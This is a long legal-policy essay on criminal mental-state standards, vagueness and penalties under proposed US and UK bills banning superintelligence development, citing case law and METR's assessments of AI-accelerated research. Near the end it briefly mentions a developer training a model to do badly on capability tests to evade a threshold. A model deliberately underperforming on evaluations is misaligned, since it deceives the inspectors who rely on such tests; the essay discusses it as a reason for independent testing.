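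If the statute requires recklessness, the jury must decide whether 15% was a substantial risk and whether she had a good enough reason to take it. The law sets no minimum percentage. A revolver with one bullet in its six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing, and a man who points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger is plainly reckless. The comparison is strong if the forbidden capability is dangerous in itself, but weaker if the model would be harmless inside a secure data centre and Congress has banned it only because of what it might lead to.

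Her response to the forecast could decide the case. A jury might well acquit her if she had ordered weekly tests and told her staff to stop at the first sign of the capability, but the tests missed it. It would probably convict her if she had deleted the 15% figure from the slides for the board. Her lawyers could also question the forecast's reliability. If only one in 50 of the team's earlier 15% predictions had come true, she had some reason to discount this one.

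Under a knowledge requirement, the 15% forecast becomes her best defence. She was far from practically certain that the model would have the capability, and her estimate was too low for willful blindness. But a ban like the one Reason describes would also forbid possessing the model. If that offence required knowledge, she would commit it by keeping the model after seeing the test results, and the date on an email could be the crucial evidence. A knowledge requirement would therefore work reasonably well against people who keep or use forbidden models, but it would rarely lead to punishment for creating one.

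The gap widens when a company takes the same risk repeatedly. If it approves ten runs, each with an independent 15% chance of producing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The company would probably build a forbidden model, but its chief executive would never know beforehand that a particular run would produce one.

If the law required willfulness, she would have the same defence on the training charge and possibly another on a possession charge. To convict her of possessing the model after the test results arrived, prosecutors would also have to prove she knew that keeping it was unlawful. A warning from the company's lawyers would be strong evidence that she knew.

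### Clause 8 of the UK bill

Clause 8 of the UK draft has its own definition of recklessness. Prosecutors must show a substantial risk that the accused's activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. They must also show that she failed to give the risk "due consideration" or proceeded despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. A research director who never considered the risk could therefore face a life sentence.

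English courts no longer define recklessness this way in criminal damage cases. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The jury convicted them under an earlier House of Lords decision, *R v Caldwell*, which defined recklessness to include giving no thought to an obvious risk. The Lords quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. They held that a person is reckless only if he is aware of the risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knows about. Lord Bingham thought that stupidity or lack of imagination should not expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime.

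The Model Penal Code also requires awareness of the risk, but adds that the accused's disregard of it must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave. Clause 8 does not require a gross deviation, so a developer could be guilty after a fairly small departure from what her peers would have done.

Clause 8 is fairer than *Caldwell* in one respect, because it compares the accused with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge and expertise. A court would not judge a junior programmer by the standards of a chief scientist. But the clause is harsher on a defendant who thought about the risk and wrongly decided there was none. Under *Caldwell*, she could argue that she was not reckless, whereas under clause 8 prosecutors could reply that she had not thought about it carefully enough.

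ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, supported the drafting, so the departure from *R v G* is probably deliberate. A sensible argument for it is that the head of an AI laboratory has far more reason to think about dangerous capabilities than a child has to think about a burning newspaper, and under a test based on awareness she could escape liability by not thinking about them. English law also has a precedent in gross negligence manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence. But a conviction for that crime requires a death, and the jury must find the negligence bad enough to count as criminal. Clause 8 requires less serious fault, and the offence in clause 7 requires no harm, so a developer could be guilty even if her project failed and nobody ever built a superintelligent system.

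Clause 8 also makes the risk easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk whenever the accused's activities have produced, or are materially connected with, a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. These skills include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Clause 13 treats an improvement as material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in capacity. That definition applies only to clause 13, so a court would have to decide whether "material" means the same in clause 8.

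Suppose the chief executive trains her model in London, and the 15% forecast is about its ability to hack into computers without human direction. The chance that such a model would help produce superintelligence might be far lower, perhaps one in a thousand. But once the model shows a material improvement in hacking, prosecutors can rely on the presumption that the risk of superintelligence was substantial. Models often get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so the presumption could apply to much of ordinary model development.

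The draft does not make clear whether the accused could rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The rule on breaches of the prescribed precautions applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption has no such qualification, which suggests that it may be conclusive. British courts might soften it under the Human Rights Act to protect the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drug statute appeared to put a burden of proof on the accused, but the House of Lords said that judges could read it as requiring the accused only to raise some evidence. Parliament could avoid the dispute by adding the same qualification to the presumption of substantial risk.

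The chief executive would then have to defend her decision to proceed. The court must consider whether the risk was foreseeable and whether she acted on warnings and test results. It must also consider any precautions she took beyond those the government prescribed, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence from being developed, rather than to contain a dangerous system after it exists. Clause 22 gives individuals a separate defence if they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might be doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The 15% forecast would make it very hard for her to show that she could not have known. The defence might help an engineer whose managers lied about what she was building.

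### Weighing recklessness against willfulness

Recklessness suits a ban on development because developers can only roughly forecast a model's capabilities before training and must learn the rest from tests. If the law requires knowledge, the chief executive in the example can take a 15% risk without being punished. Under a recklessness standard, she is liable as soon as she takes the risk, while she can still cancel the run.

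Critics reply that a recklessness standard would turn ordinary research judgment into a crime, and Reason objects to the US bill partly because it covers reckless violations. Research directors routinely approve experiments on incomplete evidence. Jurors would see only the cases in which the model exceeded the legal limit, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A director who fears prison might reject a run with a 1% risk of exceeding the limit, and the public would lose a useful model. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Ruan*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ruan v. United States* explains that the justices wanted a strong mental-state requirement to reduce the risk of "overdeterrence", in which doctors avoid lawful and beneficial treatment because it is close to what the law prohibits.

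This objection is stronger against clause 8 than against the Model Penal Code's version of recklessness. Under the Code, a director is not guilty for making an ordinary mistake, or for making a reasonable decision about a small risk that turns out badly. Supporters of a ban may also accept some overdeterrence. Doctors who prescribe too cautiously leave patients in pain, but the case for banning superintelligence rests on the premise that research close to the line is itself dangerous.

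A recklessness standard could also discourage forecasting. The 15% estimate is the best evidence against the chief executive, and a rival who never commissioned a forecast would be harder to convict. The "due consideration" test in clause 8 deals with this, because failing to investigate can be evidence of guilt, but it exposes careless people to a life sentence. A legislature could instead require developers to forecast and test for forbidden capabilities before and during every large training run, and punish failure to do so as a separate, lesser offence.

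The case for willfulness is that training a model is normally lawful work, the line between legal and illegal training may be technical, and nobody should risk 20 years in prison for crossing it without realising. The usual objection, that anyone can claim ignorance of the law, is not very strong against the heads of large AI companies. They have legal departments, some would have lobbied against the ban, and under *Bryan* prosecutors would not normally have to prove that the defendant knew the particular provision.

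Uncertainty about the model is harder for the prosecution to overcome. A company could ask its lawyers for an opinion that a new model assists with AI research but does not automate it. If the chief executive gave the lawyers all the facts and honestly relied on their opinion, she did not know that her conduct was unlawful, even if the lawyers were wrong. A wealthy company can keep looking until it finds lawyers willing to write such an opinion. A clearer definition of the banned act would reduce the problem, but a willfulness requirement would still not cover an executive who knowingly takes a 15% risk.

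Recklessness, as the Model Penal Code defines it, is therefore the better choice for the offence of training a forbidden model. Willfulness makes more sense for prison terms attached to technical licensing and record-keeping rules, where an honest misreading is more likely and does less harm. Congress would need to write the Code's definition into the statute, because federal law has no general definition of recklessness and American courts in civil cases sometimes apply the word to people who never noticed an obvious risk.

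## Defining the banned act so that a developer can know it

A recklessness requirement protects a developer only if she can tell what the law forbids. Legislators can define the crime by what a system can do, by precursors (early traits that may lead to superintelligence), by a measurable input such as computing power, or by the lack of a licence. A developer can check her computing power and her licence before she starts training. Capabilities and precursors mostly show up in tests of the trained model, and experts may disagree about the results. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses all four definitions. ControlAI's UK draft relies on capabilities, precursors and official orders. The draft also makes large suppliers report on computing power but sets no general limit on its use.

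### Four definitions compared

| Definition | What the developer knows before training | What only testing reveals | How she could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as outperforming humans in most domains | A rough forecast | Whether the system qualifies, which may depend on the choice of tests | Avoid revealing tests, or split the work among several systems |
| Precursor, such as automating AI research | Whether she is aiming for it, and a rough forecast | How strong the trait is | Train for a related lawful skill, such as programming |
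| Computing power | The planned total | Very little | Use more efficient methods to stay below the limit |
| No licence, or disobeying an order | Whether she has a licence or has received an order | Whether the model meets the licence's conditions | Mislead the agency, or move the work abroad |

Defining the banned act by a system's capabilities comes closest to what the sponsors fear, but small changes in wording can decide who is a criminal. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on the day OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. The sponsors' first definition covered systems that match human performance, so prosecutors could have quoted him in court. The later version no longer covers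 systems that only match human performance, but a jury would still need to know whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert, because a model can easily outperform the average adult but not the expert.

Computing power is much easier to check. Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the US bill's threshold of 10^25, and two trillion more tokens would put the model over it.

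A developer could try to stay under the threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model. Legislators can prevent this by counting the earlier computation too, as California's SB 53 does. Better training methods are a harder problem. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A fixed limit would therefore miss some of the progress that worries the sponsors, while still covering large models that pose little danger.

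A licensing offence gives the clearest warning, since a company knows whether it holds a charter. The law still has to specify who needs one, which the US bill does with the compute threshold. Orders also give clear warning. Under clause 29 of the UK draft, the Home Secretary can issue an emergency direction to a developer who has broken no law, if a model's precursor skills pose a material risk to national security. The direction must state its grounds and the activities it covers, and it lasts at most six months unless the Home Secretary renews it. A developer who ignores it can hardly claim ignorance of what the law required. The weakness of orders is that officials have to discover the danger first.

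### The precursors in each bill

S. 5493 defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, including hacking. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, Reason reports. Casar said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to the Orlando Advocate. A system with any one of the six traits falls under the ban. A chemistry model that could design a nerve agent but had no general abilities would apparently qualify.

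ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. The only resource it names is computing power. The four skills (hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology) count only if the system can use them "independently", without meaningful human direction over the important steps. A chatbot that helps a fraudster write emails would not have the manipulation skill, but a system that chose its victims and persuaded them to send money might.

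Clause 7 of the draft comes close to banning these skills outright. It counts any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of them as facilitating superintelligence, which can carry a life sentence. Suppose a security firm in Manchester trains a model to break into networks, with its clients' permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses it finds. The same model could break into a stranger's network, so the firm may have deliberately improved the hacking skill. The clause expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

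An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one the draft names is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals or methods of the research, and no person has approved them before each material stage. The research can include generating training data and designing AI chips. An engineer who approves a list of experiments and lets a model run them overnight would probably be within the law. If the model changes the list and continues without approval, whether this is legal depends on whether the new experiments count as a "material stage", a term the draft doesn't define.

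Both the accelerant offence and the rule on improving skills depend largely on the developer's aim, which she knows before training begins. This makes them fairer than a ban on whatever traits a model turns out to have. They are also easier to evade, because a company that wants an automated researcher can claim to be building a programming assistant.

### Whether existing models already qualify

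Reason argues that the US bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for any harm it had done. This objection is weak by itself, because the law already forbids unauthorised possession of smallpox. Reason's main objection is that the ban covers existing models, and the evidence for this is strongest for hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 edition of the company's safety framework applied that level to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model that can do this almost certainly has the capacity to hack.

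OpenAI's lawyers might point out that the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Reason describes the ban as covering systems that "display" a listed trait, and a model that always refuses might not display it. But OpenAI would probably still possess a version without the safeguards, and a thief who stole the public version might be able to remove the refusals through further training. If refusals were enough to avoid the ban, a company could legally keep a very dangerous model by training it to refuse.

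It is much harder to say whether any model can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

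A prosecutor could call that great acceleration, but a defence lawyer could point to the lower end of the range, where the pace rose by less than a third. The answer also depends on the measure and the baseline. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also compared 2026 with a period in which researchers already used AI, while the employees compared themselves with having no AI.

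METR reported that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' claim that today's models can automate research. Reason notes that the word "automate" in the bill has no qualifier such as "greatly". A model that writes and runs code for experiments already qualifies if automating one part of the research is enough, but probably no model qualifies yet if it must do the whole job.

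Even people with access to the data disagree about such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

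Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Prosecutors could demand the redacted material, but they would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt something METR describes as very uncertain. Reason is therefore probably right that the US bill covers some existing models, mainly because of hacking. The research trait is a much less certain basis for a conviction.

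The UK draft is more lenient toward existing models because it does not criminalize possession. A London company could keep using a model with strong precursor skills unless the Home Secretary ordered it to stop, but it could not deliberately improve those skills. The draft's definition of superintelligence is a bigger risk for the company because it may cover a system that can "circumvent" or "subvert" the authorities, even if that system is not more intelligent than people. A model that can break into well-defended government networks might already meet the definition, and anyone who intentionally operated it could face life in prison.

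### The constitutional rule against vague crimes

The US Constitution's due process guarantee bars Congress from passing a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits or that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. That part counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The Court held that this required too much guesswork.

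The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would raise the same difficulty on its own, because nobody has built a superintelligent system and courts would have to imagine the path to one. The list of six traits helps a great deal if a court treats it as complete. The justices also said in *Johnson* that they did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, although business people had to guess what a jury would consider unreasonable. A word like "greatly" therefore does not by itself make a law unconstitutionally vague.

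Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged the ordinance before the village enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, noting that businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court also said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal penalties, because the consequences are less severe. An AI company can get legal advice much more easily than a shop selling pipes, but its executives could face 20 years in prison.

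The Court added in *Hoffman Estates* that a mental-state requirement can reduce vagueness, especially when the complaint is lack of notice. How much it helps depends on what the defendant must know. An executive may know that her model has doubled the pace of research but not whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Requiring knowledge of the facts, or recklessness about them, would not help her, but requiring willfulness would, because prosecutors would have to show she knew that her conduct was unlawful.

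Even a law that punishes only willful violations needs a reasonably definite rule. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a Georgia sheriff who had beaten a prisoner to death argued that a ban on willfully violating constitutional rights was too vague. The main opinion saved the law by limiting it to rights that the Constitution or the courts had already made specific, whereas no court has yet defined "greatly accelerate."

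A mental-state requirement does even less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If every leading company owns a model that arguably breaks the law, the government can choose which company to prosecute. An administration could charge a company whose chief executive had criticised the president and leave a friendlier rival alone. This is a strong reason to define the banned act clearly, even for people with little sympathy for AI executives.

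British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be reasonably clear. The House of Lords likewise held in *R v Rimmington* (2005) that people must be able to know what is forbidden before they do it.

### When an agency can define the crime

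Congress could leave the details to an agency. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), two men had grazed sheep in a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations required. Congress had authorised the regulations and set the punishment for breaking them. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary was filling in details rather than making law, so the government could prosecute the men.

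*Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to the problem of AI. Chemists were inventing new drugs faster than the government could ban them, so Congress let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making one of these drugs, Euphoria. The Court normally requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it did not decide whether criminal laws need a stricter standard because this law would have met one anyway. The Attorney General had to consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, publish 30 days' notice, and let the ban lapse after a limited time.

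Congress could use the same structure for AI by setting the maximum sentence itself and letting the Department of Artificial Intelligence ban a newly discovered precursor for a year, after publishing evidence that it posed an imminent hazard. The statute should grant this power explicitly, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A guidance document explaining what "greatly" means might therefore not bind a judge. Broad delegation also carries some legal risk, since three justices dissented when the Court kept the intelligible-principle test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

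Parliament can delegate more freely. Under the UK draft, the Home Secretary can add new precursor skills and accelerants by regulation if both Houses approve. Adding an accelerant would extend an offence that carries life imprisonment, so Parliament might reasonably require a full Act instead.

### Drawing a clearer line

A numerical threshold would answer much of Reason's objection. The department could publish a set of AI research tasks and ban models that complete more than a specified share without human help. A developer could then run the tests to find out whether her model was banned, although she couldn't be sure before training it. She might train the model to do badly on the tests, so inspectors would need to run their own versions. The UK draft lets ministers set thresholds for improvements in precursor skills, but these count only as evidence, which a jury may reject. Legislators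 could give developers more certainty by promising not to prosecute anyone whose model stays below the threshold, unless she manipulated the tests.

An advance ruling can help before training starts. Under the US law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would be legal. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the deal is lawful, which prosecutors can try to rebut. An AI agency could approve a training plan that fixed the amount of computation, the testing schedule and the results that would require the company to stop, though it couldn't promise that the trained model would be legal. A developer who followed the plan honestly would be safe from prosecution for training the model, even if the model unexpectedly gained a forbidden skill.

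She would also need time to deal with the model once she discovered the skill. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens address the same problem, since a diagnostic laboratory cannot know in advance that a patient's sample contains anthrax. The rules generally exempt such a laboratory from registration if it reports the finding and destroys or transfers the sample within seven days. An AI company could have a similar period to report the model, secure it and then delete or modify it. Using the model for research during that week should remain a crime, because a model that can automate AI research could do a lot of it in seven days. The deadline should also run from the date of a compulsory test, or companies would have a reason to put off finding out.

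## Felony or misdemeanor, and how large the penalties

Nearly everyone would punish a developer who builds a dangerous model on purpose more harshly than one who reports it a day late. Legislators separate such offences by giving each its own maximum prison term, which determines whether it is a felony or a misdemeanor under US federal law. Companies cannot go to prison, so legislators must decide how to calculate their fines and whether a court can also order the model destroyed or the business closed.

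### What changes when a crime becomes a felony

To charge a felony, a federal prosecutor must normally persuade a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens that there is probable cause to believe the accused committed it. She can file a misdemeanor charge without a grand jury. The right to a jury trial extends to misdemeanors that carry more than six months in prison. If Congress capped the sentence for filing a report late at six months, a judge could try the case without a jury.

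A felony conviction has consequences that outlast the sentence. Felons usually cannot own a gun or sit on a federal jury, and all but two states bar them from voting, at least while they are in prison. For an AI executive, the professional damage would probably matter more. She could lose her security clearance, and federal agencies could refuse new contracts to her and her company, usually for up to three years.

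The grade also affects whether anyone brings charges. A misdemeanor with a $200,000 fine may not justify years of work against a company that can afford excellent defence lawyers. A felony is worth more effort, but prosecutors and jurors may balk if the punishment seems too harsh. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief's life. Similarly, a prosecutor might decline to charge a careless engineer if the only available charge carries 20 years. A lesser offence would let her offer the engineer a reduced charge in return for testimony against the chief executive.

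Britain no longer divides crimes into felonies and misdemeanors. Magistrates hear minor cases, the Crown Court tries serious ones before a jury, and many offences can go to either court. ControlAI's draft provides only for "conviction on indictment", which in England means the Crown Court, even for its two-year offences. A manager who refused to unlock a server room for an inspector would therefore get a jury trial. Allowing magistrates to hear such cases would make the inspectors' powers much easier to enforce.

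### Why a 20-year maximum rarely means 20 years

The US bill's 20-year maximum falls within Class C, which covers maximums of at least 10 but less than 25 years, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The bill has to state the number of years as well as the class, because a separate federal provision, which OpenJurist reproduces, limits sentences for Class C felonies to 12 years unless the law defining the offence specifies a higher maximum.

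The class matters more for probation. A judge cannot sentence an individual to probation for a Class A or B felony, but can for a Class C felony unless the statute says otherwise. The US bill's 20-year maximum makes its offence a Class C felony, so a convicted executive could avoid prison altogether. If Congress raised the maximum to 25 years, the offence would become a Class B felony and the executive would be ineligible for probation.

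The federal sentencing guidelines assign each crime a level from 1 to 43 and adjust it for what the offender did. For someone with no criminal record, the recommended range first reaches 20 years at level 37, one level below the starting point for second-degree murder. More than nine in ten convicted federal defendants plead guilty, which usually takes off three levels, so even an offender at level 38 would drop to a range of 14 to 17½ years by pleading guilty. Testifying against other people can reduce the sentence much further. The guidelines have no entry for illegal AI development, so judges would have to look for a similar crime until the US Sentencing Commission wrote one.

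A defendant convicted of several offences can face a longer total sentence than the maximum for any one of them. An executive who trained, kept and sold a forbidden model might face three separate charges, and a judge could order the sentences to run one after another, for a theoretical total of 60 years.

### Felonies without proof of a guilty mind

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a felony must require proof of a mental state. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), a man sold an undercover wildlife agent a necklace made of hawk and owl talons. Selling parts of protected birds was a felony punishable by up to two years in prison, and the statute specified no mental state. The Sixth Circuit held that the felony provision violated due process because two years was not a small penalty and a felony conviction would badly damage the man's reputation.

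The Third Circuit upheld the same provision in *United States v. Engler* (1986). Older Supreme Court decisions supported that ruling, including *United States v. Balint* (1922), which allowed prosecutors to convict people of selling narcotics without proving they knew what the drugs were. Congress added the word "knowingly" to the bird felony in 1986, but the Supreme Court has never resolved the constitutional question. In *Staples*, it declined to adopt a general rule that every felony requires a mental state unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

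*Engler* is closer to what the Supreme Court has decided. But the sentence in the US AI bill is ten times the one in *Wulff*, and a court might well find that too much for an offence that requires no guilty mind. The answer could also depend on where prosecutors brought the case. The Sixth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI trains models in Memphis, but not those in California, where most of its American rivals are based.

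Legislators usually avoid the problem by keeping strict-liability offences minor. The bird law now has a misdemeanor with no stated mental state and a maximum sentence of six months, alongside the felony for knowing sales. The Model Penal Code is stricter and allows no prison term for a strict-liability offence. A conviction for such an offence proves little about how much the offender is to blame, so it cannot justify much punishment. These offences are also easy to prove, which makes them useful for enforcing routine duties.

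### Fines based on gain, turnover and time

The default federal maximum fine of $500,000 for a company is too small to matter to a large AI developer. Section 3571(d) of the federal criminal code allows an alternative maximum of twice the gross gain from the crime or twice the gross loss to others, which can be much larger. If a company made $400 million by selling a forbidden model, the fine could reach $800 million.

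That formula works poorly for a ban on development. A company that trains a forbidden model and never releases it may have made no money and caused no loss, so the maximum would go back to $500,000. Investors might value the company at billions of dollars more because of the model, but its lawyers would argue that the shareholders gained, not the company. Judges can also decline to use the formula if it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

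Prosecutors must also prove the gain or loss to a jury. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. A gas company had stored liquid mercury without a permit, and the law allowed a fine of $50,000 for each day of violation. The trial judge accepted a calculation of 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million, and ordered the company to pay $18 million in fines and community projects, but the jury had never decided how many days the violation lasted.

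Daily fines work better for AI training than for mercury storage, because data-centre logs record when a training run started and stopped, and prosecutors would only need to show the jury those dates. A fine based on annual revenue would also need a jury finding in the United States, but a company's audited accounts would normally establish the figure.

ControlAI's UK draft bases its main fine on turnover in the business year before the offence, which favours companies that are growing fast. If a company's turnover triples in a year, a fine of 10% of the earlier year's turnover is about 3.3% of the new turnover. A company with no sales would face a maximum of £18 million, however much it had raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, and £18 million is less than 1% of that. A legislature could deal with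 this by adding a third way to calculate the maximum, such as twice what the company spent on the illegal project.

The draft also refers to the turnover of the "person" convicted and does not mention the rest of a corporate group. Google DeepMind, for example, is a London-based laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A British subsidiary with a turnover of £1.5 billion could be fined at most £150 million, even if its parent took in £300 billion. Prosecutors could also charge the parent if it had directed the work in London, but counting the whole group's turnover, as European competition law does, would be simpler.

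Another ambiguity is in Clause 10, which treats a person who continues an illegal activity as committing the offence on each day. Prosecutors might argue that each day carries its own fine of up to 10% of annual turnover. Ten days could then cost a company a full year's turnover. The drafters probably intended a much milder penalty, since they also provided a daily fine for continuing offences, which would add up to 5% of annual turnover over a year.

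### Taking and destroying the model

A fine alone would leave a company in possession of the forbidden model. The UK draft therefore makes a destruction order mandatory after a conviction. Sanders and Casar's summary instead has the new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and does not mention a conviction. The second approach is better suited to a dangerous model, because a criminal case can take years.

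American regulators have not needed a criminal case to order companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

Destroying the model early could weaken a later prosecution. Under clause 27 of the UK draft, the Home Secretary can order a company to keep a system as evidence, even if the system is dangerous. Investigators could keep the test results and let the company delete the weights, but the defence would object that it could no longer run its own tests. A fairer procedure would let experts from both sides examine the model on an isolated government computer for a few weeks before it is deleted.

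It is also hard to be sure that every copy is gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A destruction order depends partly on the honesty of the people who receive it, so the law needs a serious penalty for hiding a copy. The UK draft's order also covers any "derivative" of the model. This might include a smaller model that a customer trained on its answers, perhaps without knowing that the original was illegal.

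The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution limits forfeiture as well as fines. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash that he had not reported to customs. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. A judge would probably let the government take the weights of a forbidden model, because nobody has a right to keep something it is illegal to possess. According to Tom's Guide, the US bill would also let the government seize assets associated with a violation. If those assets included a $10 billion data centre and the violation was a paperwork error, the owner would have a strong constitutional argument against the seizure.

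### Dissolving the company

MeriTalk reads the sponsors' "corporate death penalty" as permanent closure, which would go further than any fine. Courts have almost never closed a large company because of a crime. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010.

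Arthur Andersen, a private accounting partnership, is the famous exception, though no judge ordered it to close. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed the year before. Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs or moved to other firms. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had no business left. Wrongly dissolving a company is much more dangerous than wrongly fining it, because a fine can be repaid.

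Under the federal sentencing guidelines, if a company operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the judge should set the fine high enough to take all its net assets. That rule could apply to a start-up founded after the ban to build superintelligence in secret, but it would not apply to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

The closest precedent for revoking an AI company's charter comes from banking. Since 1992, federal regulators have been able to terminate a national bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction. They must consider whether senior executives knew about the crime, whether the bank cooperated and whether the local community would lose banking services. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in 2024, it paid about $3 billion in penalties and accepted a limit on the size of its US business but kept its charter.

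The main objection to dissolution is that it punishes employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Supporters could reply that shareholders profit when a company takes illegal risks, and that skilled engineers can find other jobs. The point about shareholders is fair for investors who knew what the company was doing, but less so for someone whose pension fund owns a few shares. The reply also doesn't address the harm to office staff, or to customers whose products depend on the company's models.

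Dissolving an AI company might spread its technology. When a company closes, somebody has to sell its assets to pay its creditors, and an AI company's models may be its most valuable assets. Its researchers would take their knowledge to competitors, perhaps in other countries. A court would have to confiscate the forbidden models before it dissolved the company. After that, if the government had also withdrawn the company's charter for advanced AI, closing the rest of the business would add little safety.

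Corporate probation is a less drastic option. A judge can put a company on probation for one to five years for any felony, because the ban on probation for the most serious felonies applies only to individuals. Probation conditions for an AI company could include an independent monitor with access to its computing records.

### A graded scheme

Many regulatory laws rank violations by seriousness, including the Clean Water Act. A US ban on AI development could do the same:

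| Conduct | Mental state | Maximum for individuals | Sanctions on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a report late or leaving something out | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | No prison term | Daily civil penalty |
| Withholding a required report or skipping a required test | Willfulness | Misdemeanor, one year | Larger daily fine |
| Training a large model without a charter, or ignoring an order to stop | Willfulness | Felony, five years | Fine based on group turnover |
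| Lying to inspectors, manipulating tests or hiding copies of a model | Intent to deceive | Felony, ten years | Fine based on group turnover, and probation with a monitor |
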